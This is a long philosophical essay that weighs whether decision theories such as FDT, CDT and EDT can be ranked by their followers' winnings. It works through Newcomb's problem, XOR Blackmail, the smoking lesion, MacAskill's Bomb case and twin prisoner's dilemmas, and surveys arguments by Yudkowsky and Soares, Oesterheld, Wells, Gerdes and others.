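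That post and the critic draw the line in premise 1 in different places. The critic counts updatelessness as part of decision theory, so he thinks one can debate it without first settling what an agent is. But updatelessness is meant to produce behaviour such as refusing to pay once the blackmail has arrived, and the 2026 post argues that this refusal needs metaphysical support as well. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject both positions. They say in a footnote that they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations and talk about a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition. Some commenters on the 2026 post defend them by arguing that a CDT agent in a deterministic world also considers acts she will never perform, and nobody accuses her of believing that the worlds where she performs them exist.

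Premise 3 is hard to deny, given how the published versions of the two theories work. A defender of FDT could more easily attack premise 6 by arguing that GDT's success is a reason to prefer it, but that its failures elsewhere outweigh that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the occasional successes of alphabetical decision theory in much the same way.

However, GDT's failures are hard to find among the standard problems. Nobody in Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker or the blackmail cases shares the player's genome, so a GDT agent does what a CDT agent would do and earns the same. Over the whole list of problems on which FDT's defenders compare theories, GDT never does worse than CDT, and it does better once we make the twins identical. GDT ranks below CDT only if we add a problem in which twins share genes but decide differently.

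### Why GDT's winnings don't count

The critic gives two reasons for dismissing GDT's success. Nobody has argued that the genetic conception is useful or intuitive, and this conception alone produces the cooperation. Besides, he says, the agent is no longer facing the same problem. On the physical conception, the dilemma involves two agents and four possible outcomes. On the genetic conception, it involves one agent in two rooms and only two possible outcomes. The person in the other room is you, not merely someone whose choices match yours. (One could reply that the rooms, the people and the money are all the same as before.)

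It matters which of these reasons we accept. If the only trouble is that nobody has argued for the conception, FDT's defenders can fix this by arguing for theirs. If changing the conception creates a new decision problem, even a perfect argument for the algorithmic conception wouldn't help, because CDT and FDT agents would still face different problems, with no common test to compare them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer arguments that don't depend on winnings. For example, a CDT agent who takes both boxes from a perfect predictor believes that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only one. She is therefore imagining that a predictor who never errs would have erred, which they consider a defect in her reasoning regardless of how much she wins. But the critic is attacking the argument they rank first. They write that "Utility has primacy", and they consider FDT the more useful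 and general theory because it succeeds by this measure.

He compares the dispute between updateless CDT and FDT to one between two hedonistic utilitarians who disagree only about which beings are conscious. If one thinks fish can suffer and the other doesn't, they will give different advice about fish farms. But they agree that we should maximise pleasure and minimise pain, and we can't learn whether this aim is right by listing the cases in which their advice differs. To settle their disagreement, they need to find out whether fish can suffer.

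The comparison with the two utilitarians captures the critic's claim that the disagreement lies outside decision theory, but it works less well as an argument that we can't compare the results. The utilitarians count different things, so a farm that one considers a disaster might not enter the other's calculations at all. CDT and FDT agents disagree about whose acts vary with their own choice, but they agree about how much money everyone has at the end, so an observer can still compare their earnings. The critic could accept this and still ask what the earnings are evidence for.

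### A general recipe

Nothing in the construction of GDT depends on genes. Anyone can repeat it in four steps:

1. Choose the pattern of acts that you want to see.
2. Find a feature that the people involved have in common.
3. Define the agent as everyone with that feature, so that your pattern is possible and any pattern that would tempt her away from it is not.
4. Let this agent choose the best pattern that remains.

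If two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma are both wearing hats, you can count all hat-wearers as one agent. You can also count all of humanity as one agent, and then any two followers of the resulting theory will cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma. They earn at least as much as two FDT agents, and more if the FDT agents' procedures are too different for their outputs to vary together. If earnings among followers were enough to choose a conception of agency, we would have to prefer counting humanity as one agent to the algorithmic conception.

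A theory can also produce the same pattern without redefining anyone. In Douglas Hofstadter's *superrationality*, each player assumes that all other superrational players will reach the same conclusion as she does, so she compares only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. She still thinks of the others as other people. Her assumption is a belief about how they reason, and she can look for evidence that it is wrong.

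Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the twin dilemma, so the recipe might work there too. It would count the player and the predictor as one agent. We want the predictor to fill the opaque box and the player to take only that box. If the only alternative is that the predictor leaves it empty and the player takes both boxes, the combined agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes.

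It is unclear why these are the only two patterns. The twins face the same choice, so if they are one agent making one choice, their acts match automatically. But Newcomb's problem is asymmetric, as the blog Technically Exists (2024) points out. The predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box, and the player decides whether to take the other box as well. One person could make both decisions without making them match. If the player and the predictor were one agent trying to enrich the player, that agent's best plan would be to fill the opaque box and then take both boxes, for $1,001,000.

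To exclude this plan, we have to stipulate that the predictor fills the box only if the player leaves the $1,000 behind. This is just the assumption that the predictor is accurate, and once we make it, calling the predictor and the player one agent adds nothing. We would also have to explain why a single agent fails to match her own choice one time in a hundred.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty by distinguishing the agent from the predictor. They say that the predictor has an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function but isn't literally running it. The agent therefore has something like a twin in the predictor's mind. Both face the choice between one box and two, so their answers can match in the same way as those of the twins in separate rooms. The twin's answer then causes the predictor, in the ordinary way, to fill the box or leave it empty.

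The genetic conception can't treat the predictor's mental representation of the player as the same agent, because a mental representation has no genome. GDT agents would one-box only if the predictor worked differently, perhaps by cloning the player and watching what the clone did with a similar pair of boxes. So the algorithmic conception covers both the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem with one definition, while someone using the recipe has to pick a new feature, and sometimes a new stipulation, for each. This gives FDT's defenders a reason to think their conception is less contrived, but that reason concerns how well the definition fits the cases, not how much anyone earns.

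### Could results tell us which conception to use?

The critic considers a more charitable reading of the FDT papers. Perhaps some of what we want from a conception of agency concerns how decision theories behave once we adopt it. If two theories lead to different choices only because of their conceptions, then comparing the theories amounts to comparing the conceptions. Garrabrant reads the 2017 paper in roughly this way in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, where he calls it a "not-fully-formal" attempt to argue for identifying with your algorithm.

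The critic replies by asking what we want from a conception of agency. If we want decision theories to perform well when we adopt it, the genetic conception meets that standard in the identical-twin dilemma, and so would any other absurd conception designed for the purpose. If we instead want agents to think that they determine what their exact copies do, and don't merely give evidence of it, we can check directly whether a conception implies this, without working out what anyone earns in a prisoner's dilemma. He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise performance too much for this second standard to be what they meant.

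The weak point in his reply is the phrase "perform well". He means results "from the perspective of" the conception being tested, and every conception can look good by that standard. A defender of FDT could instead ask for a high score, judged from outside the conception, on a wide range of fair problems, including some that the conception's inventor didn't choose. That standard is harder to rig. It isn't obvious that GDT would meet it, and the critic's example can't show that it would, because it involves only one problem.

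His reply also assumes that we know what we want before we look at cases. He admits that this is often untrue. Sometimes we have only an intuition about a particular problem, and can't tell whether it concerns what an agent is or how an agent should choose. Someone might be sure that twins should cooperate without being able to say why. Until she works out why, she can learn something about which conception of agency is reasonable by comparing FDT with CDT. The critic has some sympathy for this, but doubts that our intuitions are usually so hard to sort.

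He tries to separate his own intuitions about agency from those about decision theory. When the other player is an exact copy, he finds it plausible that a good conception of agency should imply that you determine what the copy does. But he also wants players to cooperate when they are merely similar, and he doesn't think the algorithmic conception can support this. If the other player's procedure differs slightly from yours, there may be no single function whose output determines both acts. An FDT agent would then arguably treat the other player's choice as fixed, and defect. An EDT agent needs only a correlation between the choices to cooperate, and with these payoffs a weak one is enough. He therefore attributes his intuition about exact copies to the conception of agency, and his intuition about similar players to evidential reasoning, which belongs to decision theory.

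None of this saves the argument from results, since Yudkowsky and Soares recommend cooperation between twins because it makes more money, rather than treating it as a starting point. The concession is more useful to Levinstein and Soares, who argue from clear cases. They say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that EDT agents make the right choices in the problems involving Death, but for the wrong reason, because EDT "treats spurious correlations as decision-relevant". A defender of FDT could likewise say that identical twins who follow GDT do well only because they mistake a shared genome for a shared way of deciding. This reply is natural, but it grants the critic's point that a theory's followers can make the profitable choice without the theory being any good.

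### The smoking lesion

The critic's other example compares FDT with EDT on the smoking lesion problem, where FDT agents smoke and EDT agents refrain. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this in their abstract as one of FDT's successes. But the EDT agent in their comparison thinks of herself as a body, and the critic asks what she would do if she thought of herself as a procedure.

We can answer this with the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use for FDT. It has two decision procedures, one for people who value smoking at $1,000 and one for people who mildly dislike it. People with the lesion run the smoking-lover's procedure and everyone else runs the other one. The agent can't tell which she is running. The chance of avoiding cancer is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. To get definite numbers, suppose that half of all people have the lesion, that those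 without it refrain, and that the agent has it but doesn't know this.

An EDT agent who thinks of herself as a body asks what she would learn from her own act. In this population, only people with the lesion smoke. Given that she smokes, she has the lesion and expects $11,000. Given that she refrains, she doesn't have it and expects $990,000, so she refrains.

An FDT agent intervenes on the output of the smoking-lover's procedure. The lesion determines which procedure a person runs, but not what that procedure outputs, so her probability of having the lesion remains 50%. If the output is *smoke*, she expects the average of $11,000 and $990,000, which is $500,500. If it is *refrain*, she expects the average of $10,000 and $990,000, which is $500,000, so she smokes. The difference is only $500 because there is a 50% chance that a different procedure controls her act.

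Suppose an EDT agent conditions on the output of the smoking-lover's procedure instead of on her act. Learning what a procedure outputs gives her no evidence about who is running it. Her probability of having the lesion is again 50% in both cases, so she calculates the same two totals as the FDT agent and smokes.

Less formally, the critic argues that the correlation between smoking and cancer comes from a population of people who smoke because they love it. Someone who smokes because her decision theory tells her to is in a different group and has no reason to expect the same correlation. He considers restoring the correlation by supposing that the lesion also makes people adopt EDT, but he calls the resulting problem unfair and uninteresting because people would be punished for their theory.

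Yudkowsky and Soares include the procedures' outputs in the FDT agent's graph and leave them out of the EDT agent's model. The critic objects that these outputs are part of the structure of the world, not part of FDT. An evidentialist can include them too, unless she became an evidentialist because she doubts that the world has a causal structure. If she includes them, FDT no longer outperforms EDT on this problem.

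Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and accept that the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s, allows EDT agents to smoke. If the lesion affects choices through a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has all the evidence about the lesion that her act could give her, so she may as well smoke. Demski likewise says that EDT and CDT agents act the same way in this problem, although he warns that this isn't the standard view.

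The objection therefore removes only some of FDT's victories. In XOR Blackmail, an EDT agent pays even if she thinks of herself as a procedure, because paying is still evidence that she has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't help her either, since she pays even if she knows exactly what she wants and what she will do. An FDT agent refuses. Both agents have the same conception of agency, so we can't attribute the difference to a disagreement about what an agent is. TDT and FDT agents also act differently in the counterfactual mugging, even though both take themselves to be algorithms. By the critic's own standard, these are the comparisons from which we could learn something about decision theory.

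## The case that no neutral measure of winning exists

The result of XOR Blackmail doesn't depend on what an agent is, but whether EDT or FDT does better still depends on which agents we compare. Suppose 1,000 homeowners follow EDT and 1,000 follow FDT, and termites do $1,000,000 of damage to half the houses in each group. The predictor writes to the 500 EDT agents without termites, who each pay $1,000, and to the 500 FDT agents with termites, who refuse. Across each whole group, EDT agents lose $500,500 on average and FDT agents lose $500,000. But among those who get a letter, EDT agents lose $1,000 each and FDT agents lose $1,000,000 each.

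The ranking of the two theories depends on which homeowners we average over, even though nobody disputes what each homeowner lost. An FDT defender will say that the homeowners who receive letters are a lucky sample of EDT agents and an unlucky sample of FDT agents. An EDT defender can answer that a homeowner holding the letter belongs to that sample and needs to know what to do now.

### A measure for every theory

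In his blog post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that this trouble is general, and that there is no agreed way to tell which theory does better even on a single problem. He thinks that finding one may be "decision theory-complete", a term loosely borrowed from computer science, where solving a complete problem would let you solve every other problem in its class. Settling on a measure would then be about as hard as settling on a theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with the theory that does best by it.

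Newcomb's problem illustrates how easily a decision theory can be built into a measure of winning. If many people play and we average the payoffs of everyone who does *a*, the average approaches the EDT agent's expected utility for *a* as the number of players grows. Ian Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, therefore objects to evidentialists who argue that rational people maximise their expected return. An act's expected return is the same as its value according to EDT, so they have assumed what they set out to prove.

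Another measure is how much each player would gain by taking both boxes rather than one, with the contents as they are. This gain is $1,000 for every player, however accurate the predictor is, and it is the figure a CDT agent calculates.

Restricting the test to fair problems doesn't make it neutral. In a fair problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often outperform FDT agents. If it means subjunctive dependence, a causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored to FDT.

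*How can we compare decision theories?* points out that if any problem is allowed in the comparison, Omega can make either of two theories lose by paying people for what they would have chosen in another problem where the theories disagree.

### Rewarded irrationality

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that the wealth of one-boxers instead shows that irrational people will get rich if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and rewards it richly, and Lewis agreed.

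Wells defends their reply with a problem he calls *Bluecomb*. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he judged that the player has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer because of her eyes, even though she leaves $1,000 behind each time. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the opaque box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. In his view, this property makes one-boxers rich in the same way that blue eyes make Blue rich.

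An evidentialist can point out that Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem. In Bluecomb, the agent already knows her eye colour and learns nothing more about it from her choice, so EDT agents take both boxes, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is evidence of it.

Wells thinks this doesn't matter, because we can infer who chose well from who got rich only if everyone had an equal opportunity, which means choosing in similar circumstances. But he uses Lewis's definition of a circumstance, which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend *causally* on her present acts. An evidentialist or a defender of FDT has no reason to accept that definition, so the charge of unequal opportunity is convincing mainly to people who are already causalists.

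Lewis also looked for a problem in which EDT agents would be the poor ones instead, and concluded that there was none. If an EDT agent were certain that the option she considers irrational came with a much bigger reward, that option would be rational by her own formula.

In 2008 Arntzenius thought he had found such a problem. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and before each game you must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She loses 70 cents a game on average, while someone who always backs the Yankees gains 70 cents.

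But if we sort the bettors by what the predictor told them, Red Sox backers do better both among those told they would win and among those told they would lose. As in XOR Blackmail, the ranking changes when we compare only people with the same information. Wells accepts that this defeats Arntzenius's argument.

Wells comes closer with *Viewcomb*, in which you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An EDT agent knows that if she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that this would be a sign that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. If the fee is small, she still ends up richer than a CDT agent. Someone who looks and then takes one box does better still, but Wells calls this behaviour insane and doesn't count its success in its favour. FDT's defenders recommend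 much the same behaviour when both boxes are transparent, and they do count its success in its favour.

#### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's main example has two stages. A fair coin has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor has foreseen which you will do and has set a light:

| | She predicted you would take it free | She predicted you would buy it |
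|---|---|---|
| **Cheque in the box** | on | on or off, by coin toss |
| **Bill in the box** | on or off, by coin toss | off |

Before deciding about the box, you must either look at the light or pay $2,000 not to see it.

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and an EDT agent looks at the light. If the light is on, she expects $2,900 from buying the box and $2,700 from taking it for free. If the light is off, she expects to lose $3,700 by buying and $3,900 by taking it for free. She buys the box either way, because buying is slightly better news about what is inside.

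But before she looks, she can work out that buying will lose her $2,000 on average and that taking the box for free would gain her $1,000. She doesn't trust her later self, so she pays the fee and takes the box for free, for a net loss of $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000. An FDT agent who compares whole policies would do the same, since no policy affects the coin.

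Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and someone who pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light fits that description. *EDT and the Ostrich* defends the charge with its own case, but denies that Newcomb's problem supports it. FDT agents also one-box, and whatever is wrong with FDT doesn't come from avoiding bad news.

This example is harder for evidentialists to dismiss than Bluecomb, because a fair coin toss determines whether the box is filled and the EDT agent herself expects to do worse than the CDT agent. One defence is that she loses only because she can't bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, and they still make money.

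In another defence, Ahmed argues that Wells's comparison isn't like for like because the two agents have different evidence. At the first stage, the EDT agent knows that she will follow EDT later, and the CDT agent knows that she will follow CDT. Weatherson answers that the agents in Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, since when they choose, the CDT agent expects an empty box and the EDT agent expects a full one. If different expectations invalidate Wells's comparison, they also invalidate the Newcomb comparison that evidentialists rely on.

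#### How little the ranking can depend on

In Weatherson's coin game, EDT agents average 42 and followers of Gallow's version of CDT average 127. The game avoids Ahmed's complaint because everyone would say Up if the coin landed heads, and everyone knows this, so all choosers have the same beliefs when it lands tails.

Followers of Gallow's theory and EDT agents differ only in what they say on tails. Suppose we replace the payoff of 400, which a chooser can get only on heads, with *x*. Gallow's followers then average (108 + *x*)/4, while EDT agents still average 42. Gallow's followers do better if *x* is above 60 and worse if it is between 0 and 60, although nobody deciding what to say on tails has any reason to consider *x*. Even with the original payoff, not all causalists average 127. Followers of the version of CDT that Arntzenius defended in 2008 say Down on tails, as EDT agents do,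 and also average 42.

Weatherson concludes that these averages measure which theory you would have been best off adopting at the start. That is not a reason for a later choice under either EDT or Gallow's CDT. FDT's defenders can cite the averages consistently, but only if they assume a disputed view of what a decision theory should evaluate.

### Floating to the ground

Peter Gerdes argues in *Decision Theory Anti-realism* that we can't say which decision theory is better until we say what we mean by choosing differently. He imagines *Floating Decision Theory*, which matches CDT except when you have fallen off the Empire State Building and are passing the fifth floor. It then recommends floating gently to the ground. Floating would certainly have the better outcome, but nobody would prefer this theory to CDT for that reason.

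A commenter objects that floating is the right choice for anyone who has that option, so the theory isn't at fault. This seems right, but it moves the dispute to which options an agent has, and Gerdes thinks Newcomb's problem is unclear on exactly this. If a perfect predictor has foreseen that you will take one box, taking two is as impossible as floating. We have to treat your choice as free while assuming that it isn't. (The comparison is weaker if the predictor is only 99% accurate. A few two-boxers then do leave with $1,001,000, while nobody has ever floated.)

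Gerdes lists eight things that "this theory is better than that one" might mean. Two of them clearly reverse the ranking of CDT and EDT:

- **A miracle at the moment of choice.** Suppose that something overrides the agent's programming just as she chooses, and makes her act as the theory recommends. The predictor has already made her prediction and couldn't have foreseen the miracle. Two-boxing always gets $1,000 more, so CDT is better.
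- **What actual choosers get.** Suppose that nothing overrides anyone's programming, and we look at how people who choose each option do. One-boxers are richer, so EDT is better.

Some of the other readings put the miracle earlier, when the agent acquires her programming. Others compare people who consciously adopt each theory, or the programmers who build agents. Gerdes doesn't rank the theories on these readings because the results depend on further details, such as whether a demon punishes anyone for adopting a theory. He thinks once we specify exactly what we want from a decision theory, there is nothing left to debate.

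Another commenter compares this with chemistry before anyone knew about elements and molecules. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists all had useful ways of classifying materials, and they could easily have concluded that no way was best. They would have been wrong, and the commenter expects similar progress in decision theory. A third reader replies that chemists could test their ideas by trying to make useful materials, whereas people who debate decision theory seldom say what they want a theory for.

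### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill devised the best-known case in which FDT looks good by one measure and terrible by another. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

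CDT and EDT agents pay $100 to take Right. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent takes Left. She reasons that if her procedure output Left here, it would also have output Left in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. He considers this much worse than anything CDT or EDT agents do, because she knows the outcome of each choice and picks the box that kills her.

We could score the choice by branch, counting only what happens to people who see the bomb. They die if they take Left and lose $100 if they take Right. Or we could score it by policy, averaging over everyone the predictor has simulated. Let *D* be the number of dollars that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. People who would take Left even if they saw the bomb lose the equivalent of $(10⁻²⁴ × *D*) on average, because they face a bomb only when the predictor errs. People who would take Right lose $100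 each. By this measure, Left is better unless *D* is more than 10²⁶.

Demski defends scoring by policy in a comment on MacAskill's post. MacAskill mentions the predictor's error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible, and Demski thinks we are entitled to count them. He says anyone who states a decision problem should also specify clearly how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they deal with that whole process. He would judge a policy by its expected value according to the agent's *prior*, the probabilities she assigns before she observes anything.

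MacAskill doubts that the prior should matter so much. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski replies that his measure gives the same answer, because the best policy by your prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. Scoring by policy and scoring by branch differ only in special cases such as Bomb, where your policy helps determine what you are likely to see.

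Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, you can adopt the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor will then predict Left, and you will lose $100 once in a trillion trillion times. In that version, both measures favour taking Right when you see the bomb. They conflict only if the simulated person also saw a bomb and a note.

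If she did, we can match three measures with the three theories, much as Oesterheld suggests:

| What we compare | Newcomb's problem | XOR Blackmail | Bomb | Theory favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, with everything they don't cause held fixed | two boxes | refuse | Right | CDT |
| Average payoffs of people who have the same information but act differently | one box | pay | Right | EDT |
| Average payoffs of whole policies, over everyone who enters the problem | one box | refuse | Left | FDT |

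MacAskill also answers the argument that any parent would want her daughter to follow FDT. He argues that what a parent should hope for depends on what she knows. If her daughter is about to face Newcomb's problem and neither of them knows what is in the opaque box, the parent should hope that her daughter one-boxes. If the parent has looked inside, she should hope that her daughter takes both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains.

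MacAskill attributes the disagreement to the fact that CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas FDT's defenders mostly seem to want the best procedure for an agent to run. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you play better if you follow rules of thumb such as not bringing out your queen too early. He would use CDT to judge acts and procedures separately. A causalist could then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that it is better to be a cooperative person if others can tell what kind of person you are.

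### Winning as a guide to belief and action

Clifton and DiGiovanni's *Winning isn't enough* (2024) extends the argument to rules for forming beliefs. They think "winning" either allows almost anything or means pursuing something other than what we ultimately want.

Most people agree that you shouldn't follow a plan that you are certain is worse than another. The usual arguments from this principle show that you should act as if you were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. They don't show which probabilities you should have, or that you need to calculate with probabilities.

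One could instead favour methods that are guaranteed to approach the best possible results in the long run. These guarantees assume that you can see how your choices turn out and can try again as often as you like. They are little help to someone who is deciding how to prevent an irreversible catastrophe and may get only one attempt.

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that a method's past success is a reason to use it now only if we have some reason to think the same mechanisms are still operating. For example, gut feeling may be good for judging people but bad for predicting share prices. If our only reason is that similar reasoning has worked before, we need a further reason to trust that track record, and so on.

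Finally, people sometimes say that a theory wins because its followers do what seems intuitively right, such as refusing to pay a blackmailer. Clifton and DiGiovanni think this abandons the idea of judging acts by their consequences, and they cite Oesterheld on why such intuitions aren't an objective measure of performance. They conclude that we also have to rely on principles we accept for their own sake, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. They don't think every choice of principles is equally good, since we can reflect on which ones we find most compelling, as we do in ethics.

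Some readers wondered who the argument was aimed at. One said he knew of nobody who thinks avoiding bad plans is enough to tell you what to do. He may be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares rank decision theories by the utility each theory's followers achieve, and their argument needs a measure of that utility that their opponents should accept.

### Agreed payoffs and repeated play

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) can accept that no measure is neutral in every respect and still deny that all measures are equally good. All sides agree on the score an outside observer would assign, and by that measure Floating Decision Theory gets no credit, because none of its followers will ever float.

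Repeated play narrows the choice further. We can specify how people enter a problem, as Demski asks. We can then assign them theories at random and average their payoffs over many runs. One lucky run then makes little difference, and nobody can judge a theory by a single error in a trillion trillion runs. We can also repeat the test on other problems. Greene argues that the success of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because it doesn't generalise, and Newcomb Coin Toss is a good example.

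The kind of repetition matters. If you remember earlier rounds and the predictor always expects you to repeat your last choice, taking both boxes now gains you $1,000 but costs you $1,000,000 in the next round. Even a CDT agent therefore takes one box until the final round, so the theories hardly disagree. Wells avoids this by erasing his players' memories between rounds and having them believe each time that they are making a one-off choice.

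The results are then averages over many one-off choices. A causalist can agree that these averages show which theory is better to have when the predictor makes her prediction, but will deny that they give someone already facing the boxes a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

Repetition also doesn't tell us whether to average over everyone who enters a problem or only over those who reach a particular choice. This decides who wins in XOR Blackmail and Bomb, where what people observe depends on their policy. The psychological twin prisoner's dilemma is simpler. The twins observe nothing before they choose, so everyone who enters faces the same choice, and cooperators average $999,000 more than defectors however we sort them. (If the twins are also genetically identical, GDT agents do as well as FDT agents by this measure.)

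The remaining way to favour defection is to hold the other twin's act fixed, as a CDT agent does. On this view, a player who cooperated and got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by defecting. But no matter how many times exact twins play, nobody will leave with $1,001,000, and an FDT defender can reasonably ask why we should judge a choice by a payoff that never occurs. A CDT defender will answer that what would have happened if you had chosen differently is always something that didn't happen. Playing more rounds won't settle the dispute, because both sides already agree on what the payoffs will be.

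## Whether facts can refute a conception of agency

Playing more rounds of the twin prisoner's dilemma would show how often twins choose alike, but not what a player would have earned by choosing differently. One reader of the critic's argument thinks knowing how often twins choose alike is enough to refute genetic decision theory (GDT). If you count your identical twin as yourself, although you grew up with her and know that she sometimes decides differently, the reader thinks you have made a mistake, because the two of you did not in fact make the same decision. The reader suspects that much of the debate about decision theory is about which things you can treat as the same agent, and to what degree, but thinks we can answer this by observation.

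A second reader describes a case where the mistake costs money. Two players have the same genes but follow different decision theories. The GDT agent cooperates, and her twin defects.

### What a disobedient twin refutes

A definition can't be false. Someone who defines an agent as everyone with a particular genome makes no claim about how those people behave. If one identical twin cooperated and the other defected, she could say that a single agent had done two different things, just as one person can wave her left hand and keep her right hand still.

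The disobedient twin refutes a separate assumption that GDT needs, that if one bearer of a genome cooperates, they all do. A GDT agent gives zero probability to the twins acting differently, yet they do act differently. She could keep her definition and drop the assumption, but she would then have to estimate how likely her twin is to match her, and the definition would no longer help her choose.

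The critic accepts that the genetic conception is bad, and says that this was his point. If we reject it because twins don't always choose alike, we are rejecting it for being inaccurate, which he doesn't mind. He objects only to choosing a conception by how much its followers earn.

To see what the earnings add, we can give each theory four different opponents. These are the outside scores with the usual payoffs, assuming that the players know what they share with their opponents and that the GDT agent trusts her conception:

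| Opponent | CDT | GDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same genes, same procedure | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Same genes, always defects | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Different genes, same procedure | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Different genes, always defects | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The critic's example uses only the first opponent, who shares both the player's genes and her procedure, so we can't tell from it which of the two matters. The next two opponents each share only one of these features with her, and GDT agents earn less than FDT agents against both.

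However, the description "same procedure" still gives each theory a different opponent, and FDT agents earn more than CDT agents only in the two rows that use it. A causalist can therefore say that FDT agents are lucky to meet nicer opponents, and an FDT defender will answer that those opponents are nice because of the procedure we are testing.

The case against GDT doesn't have this weakness, because all three agents face the same opponent when their genetic twin always defects, and the GDT agent still leaves with $1,000 less than the others.

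### Accuracy without earnings

The critic's answer requires separating a conception's accuracy from its followers' earnings, and a small change to the example does this. Suppose that one GDT agent in five has an identical twin who also follows GDT, and that the other four have identical twins who always defect. The genetic conception is then wrong about 80% of these pairs. Yet GDT agents average $200,000, because cooperating with a twin who defects costs them only $1,000, while mutual cooperation earns them $999,000 more than mutual defection would. CDT agents average $1,000, whoever their twins are.

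Suppose the twins stay the same but the payoffs change to those that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his tournaments around 1980. Mutual cooperation gets each player 3 points and mutual defection gets each player 1. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. GDT agents now average 0.6 points and CDT agents average 1. The genetic conception is exactly as inaccurate as before, but its followers now do worse than CDT agents instead of much better.

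The first reader is still right that the error costs money. A player could cooperate with twins who will match her, as a GDT agent does, but recognize the twins who won't and defect against them. She would average $200,800 in the first game and 1.4 points in the second, beating both GDT and CDT agents in each. Correcting a false belief about the twins raises earnings in any prisoner's dilemma of this kind. But higher earnings don't show that an agent's beliefs are more accurate, since GDT agents can be wrong about most of their twins and still earn 200 times as much as CDT agents.

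A more direct test of accuracy would pay each player a dollar for correctly naming what the other will do. A GDT agent whose twin always defects would name cooperation and get nothing. FDT and CDT agents with exact psychological twins would both win the dollar, the FDT agent by naming cooperation and the CDT agent by naming defection. This test counts against the genetic conception but doesn't help us choose between the physical and algorithmic ones.

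The first reader thinks the facts count against CDT as well, because a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem is deluded. She is certain that there are no copies of her. The critic replies that she may know that the predictor's mind contains a copy of her, but she doesn't take it into account because she can't causally affect it.

This seems right for the twin dilemma, where a CDT agent can foresee that both of them will defect. It is less certain in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a simulation so detailed that the player can't tell whether she is the simulated one. The simulated player's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Suppose a CDT agent gives herself an even chance of being simulated and wants the real player to get the money. One-boxing then has an even chance of adding $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an even chance of adding $1,000. She therefore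 one-boxes, without giving up CDT or the idea that she is one particular body. So the reader has found a fact that could change a CDT agent's choice, but it concerns where she might be rather than what an agent is.

Another commenter suggests that people discover by experiment where they end as agents. A mafia boss, for example, comes to believe that he controls the group, while an ordinary member doesn't. We could try a similar experiment with two psychological twins by making one toss a coin and cooperate if it lands heads. Her twin's choices won't follow the coin. A causalist will say he expected this, since what one body does makes no difference to what the other does. A defender of FDT will say that the coin replaced the decision procedure in one twin, so the experiment varied her act without varying the procedure's output.

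If we instead rewrote the procedure in both rooms, both acts would change. The causalist would expect this too, because we would have tampered with both bodies. Defenders of CDT and FDT expect the same results from every such experiment, but they disagree about which experiment resembles making a choice.

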